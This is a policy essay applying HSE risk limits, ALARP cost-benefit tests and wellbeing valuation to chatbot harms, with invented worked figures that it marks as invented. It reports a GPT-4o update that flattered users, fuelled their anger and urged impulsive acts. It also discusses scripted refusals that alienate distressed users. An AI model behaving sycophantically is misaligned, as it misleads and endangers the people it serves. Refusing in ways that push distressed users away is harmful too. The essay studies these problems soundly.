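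A faulty update is the closest equivalent to an industrial accident. OpenAI began releasing one on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished by the next day. The updated GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the instructions given to the model in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, with a single default personality for all of them.

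The episode has a beginning and an end, and the operator was able to stop it, but its cause is less distinct. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, which an investigator might count as one fault or several. Sycophancy was not new either, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The update would therefore be responsible only for harm that the previous version would not have done.

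The injuries would also be harder to attribute to the event than deaths in an explosion. Someone who became delusional that weekend might not reach a hospital until June, after using other versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but it did not estimate how many people the update harmed.

At the hypothetical service, an event of this kind could be serious and still go unnoticed. With the invented baseline of 80,000 suicides a year, about 1,100 users would die by suicide in any five days. An update that raised the rate by 5% (also invented) for five days would cause about 55 more deaths, enough to pass HSE's 50-death mark. But chance alone could move the five-day total by about 65 in either direction, so even a company with complete death records might not see the difference.

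HSE's limit would allow an event with 50 or more deaths once in 5,000 years. At five major updates a year, no more than one update in 25,000 could cause such an event. By the rule of three, a company would need 75,000 updates without one to show this from experience. Each new update might also behave differently from earlier ones.

### California's single incident

Lawmakers face the same question when they define a catastrophe. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The quoted phrase most naturally applies to the deaths and injuries as well as to the property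 damage.

California's threshold of 51 people is close to HSE's 50, but it counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while HSE counts only deaths. California also has no equivalent of HSE's maximum frequency.

The law does not define "single incident". A chatbot that seriously injures 2,000 people a year could fall outside the definition if each user's crisis is a separate incident, but far exceed the minimum of 51 if the release of a faulty update counts as one incident. An earlier version of the bill would have made the broader reading easier. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, describes a threshold of more than 100 people and harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Keeping a harmful design in service for months might have counted as a course of conduct. The legislature later halved the number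 of people but removed "course of conduct", the phrase that best fits harm spread over time.

Most chatbot harm would probably fall outside the law even under a broad reading of "incident", because the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft. Flattering someone into a delusion meets none of these conditions. A lawyer might argue that encouraging a suicide should count as a crime against the user, but that argument would depend on the type of conduct rather than the number of victims.

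The definition of an incident matters less for rules based on expected harm. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues propose multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success, then adding up the results for different kinds of attack. Ten small attacks can then count the same as one large one if they do the same total damage. They found enough evidence to try this for cyberattacks, although many of their inputs are illustrative. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a limit. A similar calculation for a chatbot would multiply the number of risky conversations by the chance and severity of injury in each, but researchers have not been able to measure the last two.

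### Where the curves are still useful

When deaths happen one at a time, every event has an N of 1, and the FN curve is a single step whose height is the yearly number of deaths. The curve then gives no more information than the count. It is more useful for faults that affect many users at once, because an average doesn't show how bad the worst of them could be.

A company could draw a curve for its own updates by listing the ways an update might go wrong, then estimating how often each might happen and how many people it would affect before anyone withdrew the update. TU Delft notes that N can in principle be any measurable quantity, such as deaths, money or the area of wetland a flood would damage. For a chatbot, N could be the number of people who received a faulty version, which the company can count from its own records without knowing what happened to any of them. A regulator could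 then set limits on how often a fault may reach a million users, or a hundred million. It would have to choose those limits afresh, because HSE's reference point concerns deaths.

These curves can also show how much a safeguard would achieve. HSE's transport research separated out the train accidents that could have been prevented by Automatic Train Protection, which brakes when a driver fails to. A chatbot company could compare releasing each update to everyone at once with releasing it to 1% of users for the first five days. In the earlier example, the gradual release would reduce expected deaths from about 55 to 0.55, provided the company found the fault before releasing the update more widely.

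OpenAI tried its April update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Counting deaths during such a trial would not have helped, because among 8 million of the hypothetical service's users, about 11 would die by suicide in five days anyway, and nobody would notice one more. The company would have to look for the fault in the model's replies.

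## Weighing safeguards with ALARP and the value of a statistical life

If HSE's limits don't rule out a service, the company's main duty is to keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For each possible safeguard, it has to decide whether the deaths prevented justify the cost, so it needs a money value for preventing a death.

### The value of a statistical life

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* illustrates the value of a statistical life (VSL) with an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year. The VSL is therefore $10 million, which is the average payment divided by the reduction in risk.

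Economists estimate such payments by surveying people or by observing their choices. Many studies measure how much extra pay workers receive for more dangerous jobs. Others look at what people spend on smoke detectors or optional safety features for cars.

The $10 million is based on people each giving up $100 for a slightly better chance of survival, when nobody knew whose life the money would save. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, or would accept in return for dying. It also applies only to small risks, because someone who would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 might not have the $1 million that the same rate implies for a risk of 1 in 10. EPA has proposed the term "value of mortality risk reduction" because the usual one sounds like a price on individual lives.

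American agencies now value a statistical life at about $14 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central estimate for 2026 as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase reflects inflation and rising incomes.

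British values are much lower. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors of hazardous installations, uses about £1 million, and HSE's withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites gave about £1.65 million for 2008. The UK government publishes its values with its road safety statistics. According to *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*, a report by the transport research organisation TRL, Britain has used the same method to estimate willingness to pay since 1997.

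For a service with users worldwide, it matters which country's VSL is used. Kearsley assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income, because richer people can pay more for safety. Within the United States, EPA recommends one value regardless of income. If each country applied its own value to its own users, the same safeguard could be required in a rich country and optional in a poor one, even if it cost the same per user and saved as many lives.

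The method is also awkward to apply to suicide. Someone in a suicidal crisis might pay nothing to lower their risk of dying that week, but preventing their death still has value. A population average largely avoids this problem because it reflects what people in general would pay for their own safety. Still, most of the evidence concerns other kinds of death, and people may value preventing suicide differently. EPA proposed counting cancer deaths separately after finding evidence that people will pay more to avoid dying of cancer than to avoid dying in an accident.

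### The test and its factor

Under ALARP, the company can't reject a safeguard just because it costs more than its benefits are worth. It must adopt the safeguard if

*C* ≤ *F* × *V* × *D*,

where *C* is the yearly cost, *D* is the number of deaths prevented each year and *V* is the VSL. *F* is the gross disproportion factor, the multiple by which the cost must exceed the benefit before the company may leave the safeguard out. If several safeguards pass, the company must adopt all of them, and it can't choose a cheaper but less protective one to save money.

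The cost of a safeguard includes time and trouble as well as money. HSE deducts any savings the operator makes, so a chatbot company would have to deduct the cost of lawsuits the safeguard helped it avoid. The company might also want to count lost revenue if the safeguard led people to use the product less. The regulator would then have to decide whether to include revenue from use that makes people ill.

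HSE has never defined "gross" precisely. Its note to inspectors suggests a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable boundary, because the estimates are too rough to distinguish a ratio of 2 from 1. The factor is at least 10 at the boundary with unacceptable risk. Inspectors use their judgement for risks in between.

The factor rises with risk because HSE expects operators to pay more for the same reduction when people are already in greater danger. The rise also makes the duty change gradually between the regions on either side. Below the lower boundary, an operator that follows good practice need only consider obvious, cheap improvements, and above the upper one it must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. If the factor were constant across the middle region, a tiny increase in risk at the upper boundary could change the duty from modest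 spending to almost unlimited spending.

HSE acknowledged in its withdrawn guidance that it was unclear how the factor should rise between the boundaries. If the relative risk is 1.2, the hypothetical service's average risk is 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times the lower boundary and one-fifth of the upper one. If the factor rises in a straight line from 1 to 10, it is 2.7 at this risk. If it rises by the same proportion each time the risk doubles, it is about 4.5. A factor of 3 is within that range, but HSE's rules don't determine it.

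The factor also depends on whose risk the regulator considers. In the earlier example, where all 800 deaths occurred among 1.2 million vulnerable users, the average risk across all users was at the broadly acceptable boundary, which suggests a factor of 1 or 2. But the risk to the vulnerable users was 1 in 1,500. That is in the unacceptable region for the public, where the cost test no longer applies. HSE tells inspectors to consider the people at greatest risk, so a safeguard for these users would be compulsory at almost any price.

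A regulator could also give children's deaths extra weight, through either the factor or the VSL. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the VSL for children, to about $26 million, in calculations that test how much a result depends on its assumptions. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), it objected that the evidence came from only four studies and that a person's value would halve at 18. It also argued that doubling the VSL could look like exaggerating the benefits of regulation, and that it could give children special attention without the change. The British approach is more open about such a preference, since HSE's withdrawn guidance allowed inspectors to raise the factor when many children or elderly people were exposed, without changing the VSL.

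### A safeguard costing $50 million a year

Suppose a safeguard, such as a better system for responding to users in crisis, would cost the company $50 million a year (an invented figure). With a VSL of $14.1 million and a factor of 3, the company must spend up to $42.3 million for each death prevented. It must therefore adopt the safeguard if doing so would prevent at least 50/42.3, or about 1.2, deaths a year. The table shows how this minimum changes with other factors and with the health department's low and high VSLs.

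| Factor | VSL of $6.6 million | VSL of $14.1 million | VSL of $21.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The safeguard would have to prevent more deaths under the British value. If it cost £40 million, roughly the same amount, and the regulator used the 2008 value of £1.65 million with a factor of 3, the safeguard would have to prevent about eight deaths a year.

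These numbers are small because the service has 800 million users. The safeguard costs 6.25 cents per user. Preventing 1.2 deaths lowers each user's yearly risk by about 1 in 680 million. That reduction is worth about 2 cents at the American VSL, and multiplying by the factor of 3 gives 6.25 cents.

Nobody could detect an effect this small, because chance alone could move the baseline of 80,000 suicides a year among users by more than 500 in either direction. Even a year-long trial that gave the safeguard to a random half of users and had complete death records would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if the safeguard could prevent about 1,600 deaths a year across the whole service. At the American VSL, preventing that many deaths is worth more than $22 billion. A safeguard could therefore pass the ALARP test by a factor of a hundred or more without producing a detectable drop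 in deaths.

The same safeguard might not be compulsory for a smaller company. If a competitor with a million users also had to pay $50 million, it would spend $50 per user. If the safeguard reduced each user's risk by the same amount, it would prevent about one death every 680 years and cost 2,400 times its benefit. The competitor's users would be no less vulnerable, but ALARP would not require the safeguard unless the competitor could copy it cheaply or buy it from someone else.

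### Working backwards from the cost

When regulators don't know how well a measure works, they may leave its benefits out of a cost-benefit analysis. According to *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), an article by the law firm Arnold & Porter, EPA said in January 2026 that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of clean-air rules while it considered other methods. EPA argued that its old figures suggested more certainty than it had. In response, the *New York Times* ran a headline saying the agency had valued human life at zero dollars. EPA will still estimate the reduction in emissions, but anyone who compares only the money totals will see costs and no health benefits.

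The regulator can avoid both false precision and an implied value of zero by working backwards from the safeguard's cost instead of estimating how many deaths it prevents. The regulator asks what share of the deaths the service causes would have to be prevented to justify that cost, and then whether the safeguard could plausibly prevent that share. For the $50 million safeguard, the required share depends on how many deaths the service causes. All figures in this example are invented.

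| Deaths caused by the service each year | Share the safeguard must prevent |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.007% |
| 800 | 0.15% |
| 20 | 6% |
| 1 | More than 100% |

If the service causes 800 deaths a year, the safeguard passes the test by a wide margin whether it prevents 1% of them or 30%, but if the service causes one death a year, even a perfect safeguard fails. The regulator needs a good estimate of effectiveness only between these extremes, so the calculation shows where better evidence would change the decision.

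The calculation becomes guesswork when the plausible range includes the break-even point. Suppose experts believe that the service causes between 1 and 1,000 deaths a year and that the safeguard would prevent between 0.1% and 10% of them (also invented). The number prevented could then be anything from 0.001 to 100, with the break-even point of 1.2 well inside that range. A regulator could reach either verdict by choosing slightly different assumptions. Writing the assumptions down would at least show which of them determined the verdict.

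The method can also make too many safeguards look worthwhile if the regulator assesses each one alone. Suppose the service causes 10 deaths a year and the company has four possible safeguards, each costing $50 million and able to halve the deaths that remain (invented figures). Any of them alone would prevent five deaths and easily pass. If the company adopts them in turn, they prevent 5, 2.5, 1.25 and about 0.6 deaths, so the fourth fails. Yet all four would pass as a package, because the first ones prevent enough deaths to keep the average cost per death prevented acceptable. The regulator should therefore compare the package of four with the package of three, as well as with no safeguards.

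ALARP also covers only the risk that the operator's own activity creates. A better crisis response might save some users whose suicidal thoughts had nothing to do with the chatbot. It would prevent 1.2 deaths by saving only about one in 68,000 of the users who would otherwise die by suicide for unrelated reasons. A strict reading of the duty would exclude those lives, although they may be the safeguard's largest benefit.

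All of this assumes that the safeguard does more good than harm. A chemical company can usually be confident that a stronger valve won't cause more leaks. But a safeguard that changes what a chatbot tells someone in distress could make that person safer or drive them away, and a low break-even point doesn't help if nobody knows which it will do.

### Costs that fall on users

In HSE's usual cases, the company that creates the risk also bears most of the cost of reducing it, but a chatbot company's users may bear much of that cost. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flags about 8 million users a week. Suppose each of them loses one minute (an invented figure) to an unnecessary crisis message. At Kearsley's value of $20.27 an hour for unpaid time, which comes from the median American wage after tax, users lose about $140 million worth of time a year, nearly three times what the company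 spends.

The verdict then depends on whether the regulator adds this loss to the company's cost or subtracts it from the safeguard's benefits. Adding it to the cost raises the number of deaths the safeguard must prevent from 1.2 to 4.5. However, when a measure moves risk from one group to another, HSE subtracts the new risk from the measure's benefits. For example, storing a chemical in drums instead of a large tank protects the neighbours but endangers the workers who handle the drums. If the regulator treats the users' lost time in the same way, the safeguard must prevent about 11 deaths. This seems fairer, because the factor exists to make companies pay generously for safety, and there is no reason to discount their users' losses as well.

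Lost privacy is harder to value in money. When an alarm is raised, the company may have its staff read intimate conversations, or it may alert a parent or the police. Users who expect this may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some of them have told nobody else. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising policies, recommends describing costs that have no money value next to the numerical results, so that decision-makers don't rely on a single ratio. They can then take privacy into account, but they still have to judge how many prevented deaths would justify reading a million private conversations.

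Safeguards can also keep users from getting help. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, asked 43 mental health professionals and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an openly available language model. Each client disclosed up to seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, one at a time. The participants then judged the model's 829 replies. The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it named a specific service in only 41% of replies and invited the client to keep talking in only 14%. By the seventh message, it was about one-sixth as likely to offer that invitation as at the start.

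Clinicians recommend the opposite of this pattern. According to research that Judd and colleagues cite, asking people about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, and treatments that address suicide directly work better than those that avoid it. Their study shows that a reply can look cautious and still lack something clinicians consider important. It can't show that the replies hurt anyone or that a safeguard caused the model to withdraw. It tested only one model, with five orderings of the risk factors, and did not measure the effect on real users.

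A sudden refusal may do more direct damage. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that when a chatbot has seemed warm and attentive, a scripted refusal can feel like rejection and discourage the person from seeking help again. They compare this to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics forbids. Their main example is one anonymous social media post by a user who was left distressed and isolated by a safety warning. The mechanism is plausible, but they give no evidence of how often it happens.

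Ni and Yang propose that the chatbot explain its limits early and, when it reaches one, acknowledge the person's feelings, say which rule applies and offer several safe ways to continue. Rewriting a refusal costs little compared with building a detector, so expense is unlikely to be a good reason not to try it. The more serious worry is that gentler refusals would keep distressed people talking to the chatbot for longer, since several of the deaths described earlier followed months of conversation. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, but a company could do so by comparing how many users contact a helpline after each kind of refusal.

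### Established good practice

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation like the one above. HSE first asks whether the operator follows relevant good practice, as set out in official codes and guidance, recognised standards and the practice of the industry. Operators must meet at least this standard, however low the estimated risk. Where good practice fully controls the hazard, the operator doesn't have to work out costs and benefits, because whoever established the practice has already considered them. The operator must still show that the practice is relevant and up to date.

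This would be useful for chatbots, because a regulator could require a safeguard without estimating how many deaths it prevents. It would also help with the small competitor for which the safeguard cost 2,400 times its benefit. Once large companies have developed a safeguard and shown others how to build it, the regulator can treat it as good practice and expect every company to have it.

Ni and Yang report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all direct users in crisis to sources of help and prohibit responses that may encourage self-harm. They also cite studies in which models reliably refused explicit requests for suicide methods but handled ambiguous distress inconsistently. A regulator could reasonably treat refusing explicit requests as good practice now. How a chatbot should respond to someone who hints at despair is less settled, and Ni and Yang find no clear design standards for such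 conversations.

Clinicians may be closer to agreement than companies. Judd and colleagues scored replies on criteria that other researchers had developed from clinical standards: whether the chatbot names the risk, shows concern, encourages the person to seek support, gives a specific contact and invites further conversation. In earlier research, several clinicians used these criteria to score the same set of replies, and their agreement was substantial. But Judd and colleagues warn that their measures are not suitable as a minimum set of tests for a standard. Even if clinicians agree on whether a reply contains a helpline number, that doesn't prove that giving the number saves lives.

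State laws may eventually give chatbot developers some of the detailed requirements they lack. Illinois has prohibited language models from providing mental health services, but a rule like that gives little guidance on how a general-purpose chatbot should answer a user who mentions suicide while asking for help with homework. The gap is larger for the most powerful AI models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that their developers do not yet have the established regulations and standards from which other safety-critical industries derive detailed requirements.

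Good practice also changes, so HSE expects operators to keep looking for improvements and to adopt new technology unless they can "unequivocally" demonstrate gross disproportion. It makes some allowance for old plants, since a measure that is reasonable in a new design may be too expensive to add to an existing one. Chatbot companies would find it harder to justify the same allowance, because they can often add a safeguard for every user with one update.

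### "As far as possible"

The European Commission proposed a stricter rule in its 2021 draft of the AI Act, which would have required providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks "as far as possible", taking account of the state of the art. High-risk systems include those used in education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, so an ordinary chatbot would not usually count as one. The debate over the rule is still relevant to chatbots because it concerned whether a safety rule should mention cost at all.

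Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called the Commission's wording unworkable. A developer can always add one more safeguard, so a rule that ignores cost sets no stopping point. Read literally, the wording would require the $50 million safeguard even if that safeguard prevented one death in a thousand years. Following the rule could also make a product useless. Fraser and Bello y Villarino observe that a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour would make roads safer but defeat the purpose of driving. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be refusing every personal conversation.

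Their main evidence comes from medical devices, for which EU law uses the same phrase. That law adds that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance between a device's benefits and risks, but the AI proposal left this out. The international standard for medical devices had treated the phrase much like ALARP until the Commission objected in 2010. A later version ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risks. The change also encouraged companies to hide how they considered costs, with one trade publication telling them to record the economic impact of risks in a separate document.

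In practice, companies stopped at the state of the art, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino think often means whatever the industry already does. For AI, this could let the largest companies set the standard. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which announced in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. If competition lowers everyone's precautions, a rule based on the state of the art becomes weaker without anyone amending it. HSE's reliance on good practice has a similar weakness when that practice comes from industry habits, but ALARP also requires operators to consider further measures when good practice doesn't control the risk well enough.

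The strict wording makes clear to companies that regulators will not tolerate carelessness, and it may stop them from resolving every uncertainty in favour of saving money. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept these advantages, but they argue that ALARP can also be precautionary, because a company may stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They suggested ALARP as a compromise between the Commission and the European Parliament, which wanted risks reduced "as far as technically feasible" and added several references to reasonableness.

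The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 uses Parliament's phrase. It also applies the duty only to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate through design, development or technical information, a limit EU governments had proposed in the Council. The final text therefore leaves more room for judgement than the Commission's draft, but it has no equivalent of the gross disproportion factor. Many technically feasible safeguards are very expensive, and the Act doesn't specify how much cost makes a mitigation unreasonable.

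### Who has to prove what

A common objection to ALARP is that it favours whoever holds the cost data. Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that AI companies have an interest in resolving uncertainties in ways that lower their costs. A chatbot company knows what its engineers' time costs and how its users behave, and an outsider would struggle to dispute its figures. HSE tells inspectors to accept only realistic costs, for a solution that is fit for purpose and no more elaborate than necessary. For major-hazard sites, HSE also commissioned databases of possible safety measures and their costs, so inspectors didn't have to rely on the operator. A chatbot regulator could build a similar database with figures from several companies.

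In the worked example, though, exaggerating the cost would not help the company much. If it claimed $500 million instead of $50 million, the safeguard would have to prevent 12 deaths instead of 1.2, and a regulator who believed the service caused hundreds of deaths might still find that plausible. The company would gain more by arguing that the safeguard doesn't work or that the service causes no deaths, and most of the evidence on both points is in its own records.

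ALARP helps most by putting the burden of proof on the company. The withdrawn guidance reduced the operator's task to two questions: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? The operator must adopt any measure that looks reasonable unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE applies the same presumption when uncertainty is large and the worst outcome could harm many people. Under this rule, missing data would count against the chatbot company, which would give it a reason to collect some.

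OpenAI's faulty update of April 2025 shows how a regulator might use the second question. The company released the update without a specific test for sycophancy, though one would have cost very little compared with developing the model. A regulator could have asked why there was no such test without knowing how many people the update might harm.

The presumption is safest for measures like tests, which add information without changing what users receive. It is riskier for refusals and alerts, since a company may harm the people it wants to protect by adopting them because it can't prove they are useless. Written justifications can also become a formality. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms decisions the company has already made. HSE tries to prevent this by having a team of specialists assess each case and by requiring face-to-face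 discussions with the operator when an accident could kill many people. A chatbot regulator would need staff who could question a company's engineers and clinicians in the same way and see the test results and conversation data behind their answers.

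## Counting psychological harm

The calculations so far cover deaths, but most of the harm people suspect chatbots of causing is not fatal. A regulator has to decide what counts as a case of loneliness, dependence or delusion before it can set a limit on any of them. It also needs a common unit to weigh those cases against deaths or against the cost of a safeguard.

### What counts as an injury

Attachment to a chatbot can be harmless. A housebound person might talk to one for hours a day and be better off for it. Clinicians generally call a habit dependence only when someone tries to cut down and can't, or continues even though it damages their work, health or relationships. Hours of use alone don't establish whether someone meets that standard. The choice of standard matters because the estimates described earlier range from 0.15% to 76% of users.

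Psychiatrists usually define a delusion as a belief that someone holds firmly against clear evidence and that their culture or religion doesn't explain. Conviction comes in degrees, and a person may half-believe something for weeks before acting on it. The content of the belief isn't always a reliable guide either. A user who is certain that a chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission is probably delusional, but a user who thinks it has feelings is not delusional for that reason alone, because philosophers and scientists disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious.

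Low mood is even harder to count, because everyone has bad days. The standard American psychiatric manual requires at least five symptoms during the same two weeks for a diagnosis of major depression. Someone with four symptoms for a year would not qualify, but might well suffer more than someone with five for two weeks.

A cut-off can greatly change the estimated harm. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the average cost of a case of work-related ill health at £51,100 if the person is off work for seven days or more, and £1,310 if the absence is shorter. The gap makes sense for averages, because the longer absences include people who are ill for months. But if an analyst classified chatbot cases this way, recording one more day of absence could multiply the estimated cost of a borderline case by 39.

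### Years of health

Health economists measure illness in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They rate each state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, and multiply the rating by the time spent in that state. The loss from an illness is

QALYs lost = (rating without the illness − rating with it) × years.

If depression lowers someone's rating from 0.9 to 0.7 for six months (invented ratings), that person loses 0.1 QALYs. The UK government's standard value is £70,000 per QALY in 2020–21 prices, as a minister confirmed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025), so the loss is worth £7,000. NICE (2026), which recommends which medicines the health service in England should fund, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, which would make the loss worth £2,500 to £3,500. The government's value comes from surveys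 of how people value better health, while NICE's threshold indicates how much the health service will pay for it.

The ratings usually come from the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A user who had become lonelier without becoming anxious or depressed might answer every question as before. The simplest version of the method also assumes that people's rating of a state doesn't depend on how long it lasts or what came before it. *Annexe 3* (2020), part of a research review published by the UK government, describes experiments in which ratings did depend on both.

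The scale is especially awkward for suicide. It allows ratings below 0 for states that people consider worse than death, and a severe depressive episode might receive one. Staying alive during the episode would then count as a loss. To avoid this absurd result, an analyst has to include the years after recovery, which requires estimating how likely recovery is.

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which researchers use to compare the burden of different diseases, run in the opposite direction, from 0 for full health to 1 for death. The formula is

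DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its weight).

Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 six-month depressive episodes with a disability weight of 0.2, and two suicides by people who would otherwise have lived another 50 years (these figures are invented). The episodes and the deaths each add up to 100 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). The main weakness of DALYs for this purpose is that the weights belong to recognised health conditions, so forty million slightly lonelier users with no such condition would count as zero.

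### Years of life satisfaction

The British government has another unit that would include those users. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) defines a wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) as a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year. Surveys ask people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The value of a change is

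number of people × points × years × £13,000.

For example, if a programme raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the gain is worth £2,600 per person per year. The Treasury gives a range of £10,000 to £16,000 around its central value, all in 2019 prices. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, officials chose the lower end to be as consistent as possible with the QALY value, and based the upper end on studies of what people would pay for greater life satisfaction.

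Analysts are supposed to update the £13,000 to current prices. *Social impact made simpler* (2024), by the consultancy State of Life, puts the inflation-adjusted value at £15,300. The official base figure apparently still stands. When an MP asked the Chancellor in June 2026 whether she planned to update the guidance, she referred to the 2021 version (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

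In its guidance, the Treasury estimates that moving from "occasionally" to "hardly ever" lonely is associated with a rise of about 0.7 points in life satisfaction, worth £9,100 a year. But it says the causality is unclear. Dissatisfied people may withdraw from others, in which case making them less lonely would raise their life satisfaction by less than 0.7 points.

The method's main weakness is that it treats every point as equal. A fall from 8 to 7 counts the same as a fall from 3 to 2, and one person's point counts the same as another's, although nobody can compare their feelings directly. For changes of more than about half a point, the Treasury suggests also trying a formula that gives extra weight to large losses. The compensation for losing *L* points is

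*M* × (exp(*L*/1.96) − 1),

where *M* is average income after tax and exp is the exponential function. With an income of £25,000 (invented), a loss of 0.1 points comes to about £1,300 by either method. A loss of 3 points, perhaps from a breakdown, comes to about £90,500 instead of £39,000.

An analyst also has to avoid counting the same suffering twice. If the QALY calculation already includes a user's depression, adding the life satisfaction lost to it would inflate the total. The Treasury recommends using QALYs or DALYs when there is direct evidence of an effect on health.

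### Clinical scales and willingness to pay

Clinicians measure symptoms with questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which scores depression from 0 to 27 based on how often someone has had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Researchers can report the average change in score or count the people who reach a cut-off, often 10. That count depends heavily on people's starting scores. Suppose that 4% of the hypothetical service's users score 9 and that the service adds one point to everyone's score. It would create 32 million new cases, although none of those people would be much worse off. If it instead raised 32 million people's scores from 12 to 22, it would create no new cases, because they were all above the cut-off already.

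Average scores avoid this problem, but a regulator can't tell from the questionnaires how many points on a loneliness scale are as bad as one point on the PHQ-9, let alone how many are as bad as a death.

Economists can also value these harms as they value small risks of death, by asking people what they would pay to avoid them. If each of the 800 million users would pay a hypothetical £2 a year to avoid a small risk of dependence, avoiding it would be worth £1.6 billion a year. The UK government cautions in its appraisal guide that people's answers are often biased or inconsistent, and it prefers to infer values from their behaviour when good data exist. For chatbots, behaviour could be even more misleading than answers, because someone who depends on a chatbot may pay to keep using it.

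Different methods can also give different values for the same harm. The Treasury's guidance compares two sets of estimates for customers of Anglian Water, an English water company. Researchers valued sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 based on the drop in life satisfaction among people who had been flooded, and at £101,500 based on what people said they would pay to reduce the risk. For flooding outside the home, the figures were £16,375 and £7,200. The Treasury thinks the difference may arise partly because the first method deals with real floods and the second with hypothetical ones.

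### Eight million slightly less satisfied users

Suppose the hypothetical service lowers the life satisfaction of 1% of its users, or 8 million people, by 0.1 points for a year (invented figures). The loss is 800,000 WELLBYs, worth £10.4 billion. HSE values a fatal injury at £2,264,000, so the loss is equivalent to about 4,600 deaths. That comparison mixes 2019 and 2025 prices, and using State of Life's updated WELLBY value raises the figure to about 5,400.

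A safeguard costing £40 million a year would pay for itself by preventing 0.4% of this loss, even without a gross disproportion factor. But the total depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows by changing one in each row. Every input except the money values is invented.

| Assumption | Value of the loss | Equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | £10.4 billion | 4,600 |
| WELLBY worth £10,000 | £8 billion | 3,500 |
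| WELLBY worth £16,000 | £12.8 billion | 5,700 |
| Loss of 0.01 points | £1 billion | 460 |
| Loss lasts one month | £0.9 billion | 380 |
| 10% of users affected | £104 billion | 46,000 |
| The other 99% of users each gain 0.001 points | £0.1 billion | 46 |

The official range for the value of a WELLBY makes little difference compared with the rest. In the last row, a gain of a thousandth of a point for everyone else, perhaps from saving a few minutes on an email, nearly cancels the loss. If the gain were twice as large, the service would appear to do good on balance.

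Most studies could not detect effects of this size. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 2 points (invented but realistic), the number of people a trial needs in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2/*d*)²,

where *d* is the difference to be detected. If researchers could identify the affected 1% in advance, they would need about 6,300 people per group to detect a difference of 0.1 points. If they could not, they would have to look for the average effect across all users, which is only 0.001 points, and would need about 63 million people per group.

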